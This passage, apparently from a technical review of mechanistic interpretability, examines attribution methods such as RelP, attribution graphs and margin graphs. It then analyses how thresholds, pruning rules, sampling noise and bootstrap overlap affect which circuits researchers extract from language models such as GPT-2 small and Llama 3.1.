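The sums are exact only for the frozen model. To see how well they apply to the original, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features in both models while keeping attention frozen. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, and the size of the changes diverged more than their direction. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation is partly to blame, since it can't rescale the stream in response to a perturbation.

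### Changing only the backward pass

RelP needs no transcoder. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues based it on layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a network's output among its parts by passing it backwards through the layers. RelP leaves the forward pass as it is and changes four operations in the backward pass. The version described here is the one Arora and colleagues use for Llama 3.

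Normalisation in Llama divides the residual stream by its root mean square, and RelP treats the divisor as a constant. Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and a logit equals the first number after normalisation, which is 3 ÷ 3.54 = 0.85. Doubling the stream would leave the logit unchanged, so ordinary gradient times activation gives the two numbers scores that cancel, 0.54 and −0.54. With a constant divisor, the scores are 0.85 and 0, which add up to the logit.

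Llama's MLPs use the SiLU activation function, which multiplies a number *x* by a gate, the logistic function of *x*. RelP treats the gate as a constant. If *x* is 2, the gate is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. RelP's score for *x* is 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, which is exactly how much the output would fall if *x* were set to 0. The ordinary slope at 2 is 1.09, which would give a score of 2.18.

RelP holds the attention weights constant, so a head's output is linear in its values and no gradient flows back through the queries and keys.

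The fourth rule applies where the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. For example, a neuron in Llama's MLP multiplies the SiLU output by a second number computed from the same input. If the two factors are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but each factor scores 12, as *b* and *c* did earlier, so the scores add up to 24. RelP halves the gradient, as GIM does, so each factor scores 6 and the scores add up to 12.

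With these rules, the attribution scores across the residual stream add up to the metric at every layer. For a linear function with no constant term, multiplying each input by its slope and adding the results gives the function's output. For the product of two such functions, the same calculation gives twice the output, which the halving corrects. Every step of the modified model is one of these two kinds of function. Without the halving, attribution would double each time a path went through a gated MLP, so a path through ten of them would be overcounted by a factor of 1,024.

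This argument requires a baseline of zero. If the baseline comes from a corrupted prompt, the constants still come from the clean run, so the scores may not add up to the difference in the metric between the two runs. Conservation also fixes only the total, so it is little evidence that each component gets the right share. In the example, each factor scores 6, but setting either to zero would remove all 12.

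The better evidence for RelP is therefore empirical. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared it with exact patching on IOI in eight models and found it more accurate than ordinary attribution patching, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs.

### Circuits made of neurons

RelP needs no learned features, so researchers can trace a circuit through the model's own neurons and avoid error nodes. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. A typical prompt is "The secretaries near the cars", where the next word can be "have" but not "has", and the corrupted prompt makes the subject singular. For each of four sentence types, they scored neurons on 300 prompt pairs. They then tested the highest-scoring neurons on 40 new pairs, with the rest set to their average values.

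Circuits built from activations inside the MLP, before its final matrix, were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLP's outputs. The paper's explanation is that the non-linearity acts on each inner neuron separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to be meaningful, and the final matrix then mixes them together.

With integrated gradients, circuits of inner neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. RelP removed this difference in size and produced the near-perfect circuit of about 200 neurons mentioned earlier, using one backward pass instead of the ten used for integrated gradients. Circuits of inner neurons were also far smaller than circuits of MLP outputs in two Gemma 2 models.

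The 200 neurons are a tiny share of the roughly 459,000 at each token position, but they aren't the whole mechanism. Attention heads are not nodes in this graph, so they keep running while the other neurons are ablated. The result shows that few neurons matter when all the attention heads are available.

Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons much worse than transcoder features, but they set every neuron below a certain activation to zero. Arora and colleagues instead traced the intact model and selected neurons by attribution. They point out that the obvious comparison, running the same tracing method on neurons instead of transcoder features, was missing. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also supports using neurons, concluding that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

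Small circuits can still be hard to interpret. One neuron in the agreement circuit responds to plural nouns in several languages, which makes obvious sense for the task, but another responds positively to the English word "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns.

RelP's advantage over other gradient methods mostly disappears when the nodes are whole heads and MLPs. On five tasks from the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, the average distance between a circuit's behaviour and that of Llama 3.1 was 0.08 for RelP, 0.08 for plain EAP and 0.10 for EAP-IG. Arora and colleagues reported the best-performing variant of RelP, which if anything favours RelP.

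The edge results described earlier are harder to interpret because the paper's counts don't agree. It gives up to 500,000 candidate edges, then describes the circuit of about 100,000 edges as 10% of them, when it would be at least 20%. The upper limit of 500,000 is about right, since the 1,000 neurons that Arora and colleagues started from form 499,500 pairs and information can flow in only one direction within each pair. The 10% may come from counting both directions, which would double the number of candidates. If the percentage is correct and the count is wrong, the circuit that reached over 80% faithfulness had only about 50,000 edges. Either way, the circuit averages at least 50 edges per neuron.

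### Why attention went where it did

Anthropic's attribution graphs and RelP both treat attention weights as given. They can trace what information a head moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended where it did.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which this removes the most interesting part of the explanation. The prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends in "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally". Models are known to do this with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has edges from "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but doesn't show the model matching the second "Aunt" with the first.

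The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the text after "(B)", but does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues looked further and found three features that respond to correct answers, and interventions confirmed that these play a crucial role.

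Freezing attention would hide a known part of the IOI circuit. Some heads help by making the name movers attend less to "John", and a gradient that stops at the attention weights does not measure that effect.

Attributing the attention weights themselves is possible but complicated, because each attention score depends on a query and a key together. The attribution has to go to pairs of features, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaced the attention layers as well as the MLPs and recovered an induction circuit, though only in a two-layer model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trained GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. After this training, covering 90% of the attribution took, on average, 16.1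 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. But the graph describes the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

### Features that switch on or off

An attribution graph normally contains only the features that are active on the prompt, but sometimes the important feature is an inactive one. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that are suppressed when the model recognizes a familiar name. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing that these features are off, but the graph doesn't include them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

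Interventions cause a related problem because they can change which features are active. In the earlier example, removing the "Digital" feature lowers the pre-activation of the "DAG" feature from 2.0 to 0.8. The edge of 1.2 correctly predicts this drop. But 0.8 is below the threshold of 1.0, so the "DAG" feature switches off and its activation falls by 2.0.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often this happens with TopK sparse autoencoders. A TopK autoencoder computes a score for every feature and keeps only the *k* highest, so whether a feature is active depends on the other features' scores as well as its own. In five public pairs of autoencoders on adjacent layers of small Pythia models, setting one active feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases.

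A small change in the scores can then cause a large change in the activations. Suppose *k* is 2 and three features have scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9, so the first two are active. If an intervention lowers the second score by 0.2, to 2.8, the third feature replaces the second. The second activation falls from 3.0 to 0, and the third rises from 0 to 2.9. A standard attribution graph holds the set of active features fixed, so it predicts only that the second activation will fall by 0.2.

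Li defines a feature's margin as the distance its score must move before the feature switches on or off. In the example, the second feature has a margin of 0.1. Li's alternative, the margin graph, uses the same gradients but adds the predicted change to every feature's score, including inactive features, and then selects the top *k* again. This would give the right answer here, and it is exact whenever the part of the model between the two layers is linear along the intervention.

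The table gives median errors for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M. Predicting no change would give an error of 1.

| Intervention on one feature | Standard graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Halved | 0.702 | 0.042 |
| Reduced by 10% | 0.017 | 0.010 |

The standard graph works well for small changes, which seldom alter the selection, but experiments more commonly remove a feature. The margin graph's advantage shrinks as more features are removed at once. When Li removed all 16 active features, the margin graph was slightly worse than the standard graph. The margin graph also doesn't save compute at the numbers of interventions typical for one token position. On an A100 GPU, 48 interventions took 10.3 milliseconds with the margin graph and 2.9 with exact recomputation.

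These figures probably overstate the problem for other kinds of features. For a pair of autoencoders that keep every positive score, the standard graph's median error was 0.075, because activations rise gradually from zero instead of jumping. Anthropic's transcoders use JumpReLU, so their features jump at the threshold, but whether one is active doesn't depend on the other features' scores. Li did not test transcoders, and their features may switch on or off after an intervention at quite a different rate.

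Near-misses also affect comparisons between graphs. Li trained several autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points and tried to reconstruct one autoencoder's graph by combining another's features. This recovered 85% of the graph with all of the other autoencoder's features, but only 47% with just its active ones. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the difference. Two graphs can therefore look quite different because slightly different sets of features passed the cutoff, even if the underlying computation is the same.

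The margin graph predicted the features better than the standard graph did, but it predicted the model's output worse. Li inserted each graph's predicted activations into Pythia-70M and measured how well they predicted the change in the logit difference on subject–verb agreement. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.285 logits for the margin graph and 0.146 for the standard graph. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237, which is lower than the margin graph's.

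Li traces this to the autoencoder's error term, the part of the activation that its features miss. When features switch, the reconstruction changes by more than the model's activation does, and the error term changes in the opposite direction to cancel the excess. Li's test held the error term at its original value, so the excess remained. Anthropic's local replacement model also holds its error corrections constant, so its predictions about interventions depend on the assumption that the errors don't change.

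## What a threshold of 0.01 means

All of these methods produce many scores, most of them small but not zero. To get a circuit, a researcher must decide which scores are too small to keep. Papers and software usually give this cutoff as a single number, such as 0.01, but the number has no meaning without the unit of the scores and the rule for applying it. It could mean one hundredth of a logit, 1% of the metric or 1% of the edges, and each can leave a different circuit.

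### Five rules and six edges

Suppose the metric is a logit difference of 4.0 and the graph has six edges, with scores of 2.0, 1.0, −0.5, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.008.

An absolute cutoff is a fixed number in the units of the metric. A cutoff of 0.01 on magnitudes, which ignores the sign, removes only the 0.008 edge. A relative cutoff is a fraction of the metric's value. If the metric is 4.0, a one percent cutoff is 0.04, which also removes the 0.03 edge. Researchers can also decide in advance how many edges to keep, such as the top three, whatever their size.

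A cumulative cutoff keeps edges from the largest magnitude down until their total reaches a chosen share of the sum of all magnitudes. The six magnitudes here add up to 3.588. The largest edge accounts for 56% of this and the largest two for 84%, so a cutoff of 80% keeps two edges.

The remaining rule applies a cutoff during the backward pass. If a node scores too low, the gradient stops there, and earlier nodes get no credit for effects that pass through it. This changes their scores, so the result depends on how the edges connect and can't be worked out from the six numbers alone.

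| Rule | Setting | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute cutoff on magnitudes | 0.01 | 2.0, 1.0, −0.5, 0.05, 0.03 |
| Share of the metric, on magnitudes | 1% | 2.0, 1.0, −0.5, 0.05 |
| Share of the metric, signed | 1% | 2.0, 1.0, 0.05 |
| Fixed number, by magnitude | 3 | 2.0, 1.0, −0.5 |
| Cumulative share of total magnitude | 80% | 2.0, 1.0 |

The signed rule and the top-three rule keep different sets of three edges. The signed rule keeps only edges with a score of at least +0.04, so it drops the −0.5 edge but keeps a positive edge a tenth of its size.

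Raising an absolute cutoff shrinks the circuit, while raising a cumulative one enlarges it. In the example, a cumulative cutoff of 95% keeps three edges, 98% keeps four, and 99% keeps the same five as an absolute cutoff of 0.01.

A relative cutoff depends on which quantity the percentage is taken from. If the metric falls from 4.0 on the clean prompt to 1.4 on the corrupted one, 1% of the clean value is 0.04 and four edges pass, while 1% of the change is 0.026 and five pass. A relative cutoff also lets almost every edge pass when the metric is close to zero. For example, if the model barely prefers the right answer and the metric is 0.1, the cutoff is only 0.001.

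### The unit of the score

When the metric is a logit difference, patching an edge that scores 0.01 should change the odds between the two answers by about 1%, and patching one that scores 0.1 should change them by about 10%.

These numbers assume natural logarithms. In base 2, the metric is 5.77 instead of 4.0, and every score is 44% larger. The weakest edge's score rises from 0.008 to 0.0115, so an absolute cutoff of 0.01 keeps all six edges.

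Using probability as the metric has a larger effect in the other direction, since gradient scores shrink as the probability approaches 1. If the model puts all its probability on the two answers, a logit difference of 4.0 gives the right one 98.2%, and the three largest scores fall to 0.035, 0.018 and −0.009. Only two edges then pass 0.01, although the model, the prompt and the ranking of the edges haven't changed. Selecting edges by a fixed number or a cumulative share would give the same circuit in all three units, because these rules depend only on the relative sizes of the scores.

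The same cutoff is also stricter in a finer graph. A head that scores 0.08 passes 0.01, but if a researcher splits its output into ten features that score 0.008 each, all ten fail.

Whether a feature passes the threshold also depends on how its scores are combined across token positions. When prompts share a template, Marks and colleagues treat the same feature at different positions as separate nodes. Otherwise, they add up its effects over all positions before averaging over prompts. For example, a feature that scores 0.006 at each of three positions would fail a cutoff of 0.01 at every position, but pass with a summed score of 0.018. Adding can also exclude a feature whose effects have opposite signs. Scores of 0.05 and −0.045 would both pass separately, but their sum is only 0.005.

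Averaging over prompts can hide rare effects too. An edge that scores 0.5 on one prompt in a hundred and 0 on the others averages 0.005.

### Where 0.01 came from

The 0.01 threshold comes from the work of Marks and colleagues on sparse feature circuits. They applied absolute cutoffs to magnitudes, 0.1 for nodes and 0.01 for edges, but didn't use these values throughout.

| Circuit | Node cutoff | Edge cutoff |
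|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement across a relative clause or prepositional phrase | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Guessing a profession from a biography | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Verb agreement in simple sentences or within a relative clause | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Continuing a number sequence | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Predicting "to" after words such as "remember" | 0.25 | 0.001 |

In most of these circuits, the edge cutoff is a tenth of the node cutoff. The paper gives no reason for this ratio, but a lower cutoff for edges makes sense because a node's score is roughly the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges. If a node scores 0.1 and has ten equal outgoing edges, each edge scores about 0.01. The last circuit is an exception, with an edge cutoff 1/250 of its node cutoff.

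The same pair of thresholds can mean different things for different tasks. For verb agreement, the metric is the difference between the log probabilities of two verb forms, which equals their logit difference, and the baseline is a corrupted prompt. For the biographies, the metric is minus the log probability of the correct profession, and the baseline is zero. A node cutoff of 0.1 therefore refers to a change in the odds between two verb forms in the agreement task, and to a change in the probability of one profession in the biography task.

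The node scores may also be about ten times larger than the effects they estimate, because the paper's formula for integrated gradients adds up ten gradients without dividing by ten. If the code follows the formula literally, a cutoff of 0.1 corresponds to an effect of about 0.01. The missing division is probably a slip in the formula, since Marks and colleagues report that these scores match exact patching effects better than ordinary gradient scores do. Someone reimplementing the method should still check whether their code divides by ten.

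The node cutoff was a practical choice. For agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues set it fairly high so that people could label every node. This left 86 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.21, so the circuit reproduces only about a fifth of the model's behaviour. (The earlier result, that fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, is an average over four sentence types, which can hide a much lower figure for one of them.)

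A cutoff of 0.1 therefore reflects how many nodes the researchers were prepared to label. It doesn't show that smaller effects are negligible, and the low faithfulness suggests that together they matter a great deal. We have no particular reason to expect the same value to suit another model or task.

### Fractions of logits and shares of influence

Arora and colleagues used a relative cutoff to trace how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. They kept neurons that scored at least 0.005 times their metric, the sum of the five highest next-token logits.

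This may be stricter than a node cutoff of 0.1, although it looks far more permissive. If the five logits were about 20 each, they would add up to about 100 and the cutoff would be 0.5, five times as high. The comparison is still doubtful, because a sum of five logits measures something different from a difference between two. A neuron that raises all five logits equally gets a high score under the sum, although it doesn't help the model choose between them.

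Arora and colleagues manually excluded 12 neurons from their circuits, and the cutoff then left 257 on the Dallas prompt. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". So the diagram reflects human selection as well as the threshold.

Attribution graphs are usually pruned by cumulative share. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library that finds these graphs, uses Anthropic's pruning algorithm to make them readable. For each node, the algorithm converts the magnitudes of the incoming edges into shares that add up to 1. It then computes a node's total influence by multiplying the shares along each path from the node to the output and adding up the results. If node A supplies 25% of the input to node B, and B supplies 40% of the input to the output node, then A's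 influence through B is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1.

The algorithm keeps nodes in order of influence, starting with the most influential, until their combined influence reaches the chosen share of the total. It then prunes the edges between them in a similar way. The paper's example uses 0.8 for nodes and 0.95 for edges, while the PyPI page for version 0.5.0 of *circuit-tracer* gives defaults of 0.8 and 0.98. Because these thresholds are shares of total influence rather than absolute cutoffs, 0.98 keeps more edges than 0.95.

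The library also limits the graph before this pruning. By default, it traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those cover 95% of the probability, and it keeps at most 7,500 feature nodes. If a long prompt has more active features than that, the 80% is a share of an incomplete graph.

The algorithm calculates influence from the weights in the graph, without running the model on the nodes that remain, so keeping 80% of the influence doesn't imply 80% faithfulness to the model's behaviour. It also ignores the signs of the weights, which can make a large difference.

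### When negative edges should stay

In the six-edge example, suppose the edges all lead directly to the output and their effects add up. The total effect is 2.588. Keeping 80% of the magnitude leaves the edges of 2.0 and 1.0, which add up to 3.0, or 116% of the true total. Also keeping the −0.5 edge, which works against the right answer, brings the sum to 2.5, or 97%, so we need that edge to reproduce what the model does.

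Negative edges can also help explain mistakes by showing what pushed the model towards a wrong answer. Marks and colleagues keep them and draw them in red. As written, the cutoff that Arora and colleagues used on the Dallas prompt applies to signed scores, so it excludes every neuron with a negative score. This is reasonable for finding what supports the likely answers, but the resulting circuit can't show what opposed them.

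The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues tests how well circuits perform the task and how closely they match the full model. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark ranks edges by signed score for the first goal and by magnitude for the second. The performance measure is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and circuits that matched the model at every size would score about 1. With signed ranking, the standard method scored 2.5 on IOI in GPT-2 small and 5.6 in Gemma 2 2B. Circuits chosen this way can therefore show the behaviour much more strongly than the model does.

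Ranking edges by magnitude has its own problem when the circuit is small, because the scores we keep can cancel. Suppose four edges score 1.0, −0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for a total of 1.6, and we can keep only two. By magnitude, we keep 1.0 and −0.9, which sum to 0.1. Keeping 1.0 and 0.8 gives 1.8, which is much closer to the total.

Nikankin and colleagues therefore reserve part of the budget for positive edges. With a budget of ten edges and a ratio of 0.6, they take the six edges with the highest positive scores, then fill the other four places by magnitude. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this reduced the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's from 0.041 to 0.022. But across six combinations of model and task, it helped in three and hurt in three, even though they tuned the ratio for each combination.

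The sign of an edge's score can be uncertain. Nikankin and colleagues recalculated the scores on ten samples of the data, leaving out edges whose average score was almost exactly zero. In GPT-2 small on IOI, 9.1% of the remaining edges had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others. A signed cutoff might keep or drop one of these edges depending on which prompts the researcher used.

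A negative EAP score means that the edge works against the behaviour. In an attribution graph, a negative weight means that the edge suppresses the next feature. If that feature lowers the metric, suppressing it supports the answer, so dropping all negative weights would remove some of the connections that help.

### Stopping the gradient at discarded nodes

Researchers normally compute all the scores before dropping the nodes with small ones. The scores of the remaining nodes may therefore include effects that pass through dropped nodes.

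Suppose feature A affects the output through two later features, B and C. A's score is 0.012, of which 0.009 comes through B and 0.003 through C. B has no other input, so its own score is 0.009, while C scores 1.0 because it has other, stronger inputs. A cutoff of 0.01 removes B but keeps A and C. A can then act only through C, so its effect in the remaining circuit is 0.003, which is below the cutoff.

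Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, avoid this by applying the cutoff during the backward pass, a method they call hierarchical attribution:

1. Start at the output and move backwards through the graph.
2. At each node, multiply its activation by the gradient that has reached it so far.
3. If the result is below the cutoff, stop the gradient there.
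4. Keep the nodes that still have a gradient at the end.

In the example, the gradient stops at B. A then receives only the gradient that comes through C, so it scores 0.003 and drops out too. The method still needs only one backward pass.

Stopping the gradient can also raise a score. The rule, as Ge and colleagues write it, uses signed scores, so a node that scores −0.5 stops the gradient as a weak node does. If an earlier feature contributes 0.300 through a supporting node and −0.295 through an opposing one, its ordinary score is 0.005 and a threshold of 0.01 removes it. Under hierarchical attribution, the opposing node stops the gradient, so the feature scores 0.300 and stays. On IOI, the signed rule would remove components that lower the logit of the right name, and activating those components would no longer lower an earlier feature's score.

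Ge and colleagues tested hierarchical attribution on 20 IOI samples in GPT-2 small with 30 different cutoffs. At the same number of nodes, it consistently recovered more of the answer's logit than the standard method did.

This is a small test on one task, and it doesn't ablate the original model. Ge and colleagues use transcoders and fixed attention weights to make the graph linear, so they can calculate the recovered logit by adding the scores of the nodes where paths begin. They see this as an advantage because backup components can't become active and distort the result, as they can after an ablation. But it also means the scores and the evaluation come from the same linear graph. The test shows that hierarchical attribution is better at selecting a subgraph that accounts for the logit within that graph, but it doesn't measure how well the selected features reproduce the original model's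 behaviour.

### Nodes left without connections

A cutoff on edges can leave a node unable to receive information or unable to pass it on. When Arora and colleagues tested edges, they removed any neuron that had lost all its incoming edges or all its outgoing ones. This may take several rounds, because removing one node can disconnect others.

Clean-up can remove important edges along with trivial ones. In the six-edge example, suppose the edge that scores 2.0 starts at a head whose only incoming edge scores 0.03. An absolute cutoff of 0.01 keeps both edges. A cutoff at 1% of the metric drops the incoming edge, so clean-up removes the head and the strongest edge in the graph. Something similar emptied the small EAP circuits for verb agreement described earlier. A circuit's reported size is therefore ambiguous unless the paper says whether it counts edges before or after clean-up.

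Researchers can also build a connected circuit from the start. The usual greedy method works backwards from the output, adding the highest-ranked edges into nodes already selected, and then removes anything left unconnected. Nikankin and colleagues instead used integer linear programming to search for the set of edges with the highest total score, subject to a limit on the number of edges. They required every selected node to have at least one incoming edge, except the input, and at least one outgoing edge, except the output.

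This method found circuits with much higher total scores than the greedy method did, but they were only slightly more faithful, if at all. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the attribution scores differ from the true importance of the edges. A better selection rule can't correct this, because it still relies on the same scores.

Some researchers leave disconnected nodes in the circuit, which can make a feature seem to arise from nothing. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses such a feature in the number-sequence circuit by Marks and colleagues. The feature helps to predict the next item in a list, but it has no incoming edges, so the circuit doesn't show how the model computes it. Mueller attributes this to the method keeping only nodes with a large enough effect on the output. An earlier node can strongly affect this feature but have little overall effect on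 the output, for instance because it also acts through another route that has the opposite effect.

Mueller traced the circuit again with the feature's own activation as the metric and found earlier features that detect individual numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. The cutoffs of 0.4 for nodes and 0.04 for edges may also have been part of the problem, since they were the highest that Marks and colleagues reported. Lower cutoffs might have recovered some of the earlier features without changing the metric.

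Tracing every feature in this way would make the graph too large to read. The new circuit also included features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the texts in that dataset more than how the model continues a sequence. Mueller suggests including at least some of these local causes when the aim is to understand how a model will generalise. For editing or pruning the model, keeping only nodes that affect the output may be enough.

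## How the threshold trades noise against signal

Lowering a cutoff recovers some edges that matter, but it also lets in edges that only appear to matter because their scores are wrong. Some of this error is random noise from the choice of prompts, which varies from sample to sample. The rest is systematic error from the method itself, for example from taking a gradient where the metric is nearly flat, and its size and sign stay about the same in every sample.

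Averaging over more prompts reduces only the random part of the error. If an edge's score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.04, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.04 ÷ √100 = 0.004. With 400 prompts it is 0.002, so halving the noise takes four times as many prompts. Adding prompts would not correct a score like that of L4H11, the GPT-2 small head that attribution patching underestimates on IOI.

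### An illustration with 32,000 edges

The noise level and cutoffs in this example are invented. Suppose 32,000 edges, roughly the number in GPT-2 small, have no effect on average, and their scores contain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.004. A cutoff of 0.01 on the magnitude of the scores is 2.5 standard deviations from zero, so about 1.2% of the edges, or about 400, exceed it by chance. A cutoff of 0.02 is five standard deviations from zero, so almost none exceed it.

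With the same noise, a real edge with an effect of 0.012 would survive 69% of the time at a cutoff of 0.01, but only 2% of the time at 0.02.

| Noise | Cutoff | Expected spurious edges | Chance of keeping the real edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.005 | 6,800 | 96% |
| 0.004 | 0.01 | 400 | 69% |
| 0.004 | 0.015 | 6 | 23% |
| 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.002 | 0.008 | 2 | 98% |
| 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 84% |

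With noise of 0.004, no cutoff does well at both excluding spurious edges and keeping real ones. A higher cutoff admits fewer spurious edges (false positives) but discards more real ones (false negatives). With four times as many prompts, the researcher can use a cutoff of 0.008, which admits about two spurious edges and almost always keeps the real one.

Even a small rate of false positives can fill a circuit with spurious edges, because so few edges are real. If the model has 200 real edges with a true score of 0.012, about 138 of them pass a cutoff of 0.01, along with the 400 spurious edges, which make up about three quarters of the resulting circuit. With a high cutoff, the scores of the edges that remain tend to be too high. For example, an edge with a true score of 0.012 can pass a cutoff of 0.02 only if noise has raised its score by at least two thirds.

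When the gradient systematically underestimates a real edge, using more prompts can make the edge less likely to survive the threshold. Suppose the gradient underestimates the real edge by a third, so that its scores centre on 0.008 instead of 0.012. With a cutoff of 0.01 and noise of 0.004, the edge survives 31% of the time. Four times as many prompts lower this to 16%, and sixteen times as many lower it to 2%, because averaging reduces the noise but doesn't correct the underestimate.

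Discarding many very weak edges can remove a large total effect. Suppose a researcher discards 30,000 edges whose true effects are 0.0001 logits each. Distinguishing one of them from zero would be impractical, because reducing the noise from 0.004 to half of such an effect would take 6,400 times as many prompts. But if their effects add up, they total 3 logits, most of GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56 on IOI. Ablating all of them at once would reveal the loss, which is one reason to test a circuit as a whole even when every discarded score is negligible.

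In real scores, the noise differs between edges, and the errors tend to be correlated because all the scores come from the same prompts. The expected number of spurious edges is still the sum of each edge's chance of being spuriously kept, but the actual number in any one sample can be far from that sum.

### How much circuits vary between samples

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much scores and circuits vary. They patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time, on IOI and Greater-Than. An edge's effect typically varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. Exact patching gives the true effect on each prompt, so this variation reflects real differences between prompts. For EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the gradient added noise. The average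 EAP scores were also generally smaller than the average exact effects, which is a systematic error.

These figures describe single prompts, and averages vary much less. If an edge's scores have a standard deviation equal to their mean, averaging over 100 prompts leaves a standard error of 10% of the mean. An error that size doesn't matter for an edge far above the cutoff, but it can determine whether an edge near the cutoff is kept.

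To see the effect on circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one at random, with replacement, so that each repeated some prompts and omitted others. They then found a circuit from each with EAP-IG and compared the circuits in pairs, using the Jaccard index:

overlap = number of edges in both circuits ÷ number of edges in at least one

The average overlap was 0.56, so two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. The table gives the average overlap and the circuit error for each model and task. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model make different predictions.

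| Task | Model | Overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.21 |

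Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap is above 0.8. Only one of these eight combinations meets that criterion.

Some of the low overlap figures come from circuits that were poor to begin with. On IOI, the Llama circuits disagreed with the model on about two thirds of prompts, so their instability is less surprising. They were also tiny. Seven EAP variants gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges for the instruction-tuned model on this task, and exchanging one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.75. But the Greater-Than circuits had much lower error and overlapped no more, so poor circuits can't fully explain the low overlap.

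Sampling noise alone does not easily explain another result. When Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets instead of resampling the original, the average overlap rose to 0.79, although new prompts should vary at least as much as repeated draws from one set. The circuits were also much better. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the error fell from 0.66 to 0.15 and the overlap rose from 0.39 to 0.86. Something other than the choice of prompts must have differed between the two experiments, so the overlap of 0.56 may overstate how much a fresh sample would change a circuit.

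Changing the method can alter a circuit more than changing the prompts. For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned model, one version of EAP-IG gave a circuit with 28 edges and another gave one with 10. The second version combined scores by their median instead of their sum, and replaced activations with corrupted values instead of averages. The two circuits shared only three edges but had almost equal errors, 0.19 and 0.20.

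The circuits disagree about only a small part of the model, at least in GPT-2 small. Across 330 Greater-Than circuits found with different samples and settings, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared. Of these, 94 were in at least 30% of the circuits, and the most common, from the MLP in layer 10 to the logits, was in 91.5%. A researcher can be fairly confident about excluding most edges, but much less confident about which few hundred to include. The overlap also counts every edge equally, so it could be low even if the strongest edges were always the same.

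### Noise that more paraphrases did not cure

Paraphrases are another source of random variation, because two wordings of the same question can give different gradients. *Beyond Patching* measured this for twelve tasks in GPT-2 small. For each task, it took 100 examples with five wordings each and computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. It divided the average distance between gradients for two wordings of the same example by the average distance between gradients for different examples. The ratio was 0.13 for one version of subject–verb agreement, 0.57 for IOI and 0.81 for a task about the colours of objects. On the colour task, rewording a prompt changed the gradient almost as much as changing the example.

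The paper's own method, spectral circuit analysis, looks for directions that the gradients of many examples share, and ranks heads by how strongly they contribute to those directions. Averaging over more wordings did not make the ranking more accurate, as it should have if random noise were the main problem. With two wordings per example, 97% of the ten highest-ranked heads belonged to the manually found IOI circuit, and with fifteen, 87% did. Among the top 26 heads, the share was 58% in both cases. The drop in the top ten is small enough to be chance.

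The method's misses are consistent with a systematic error. It ranked the heads that write the answer very highly but did worse than EAP at finding the earlier heads that detect the repeated name. Using more wordings would only increase confidence in the same ranking. These gradients are with respect to weights, so the ratios don't measure the stability of EAP or EAP-IG, which use gradients with respect to activations.

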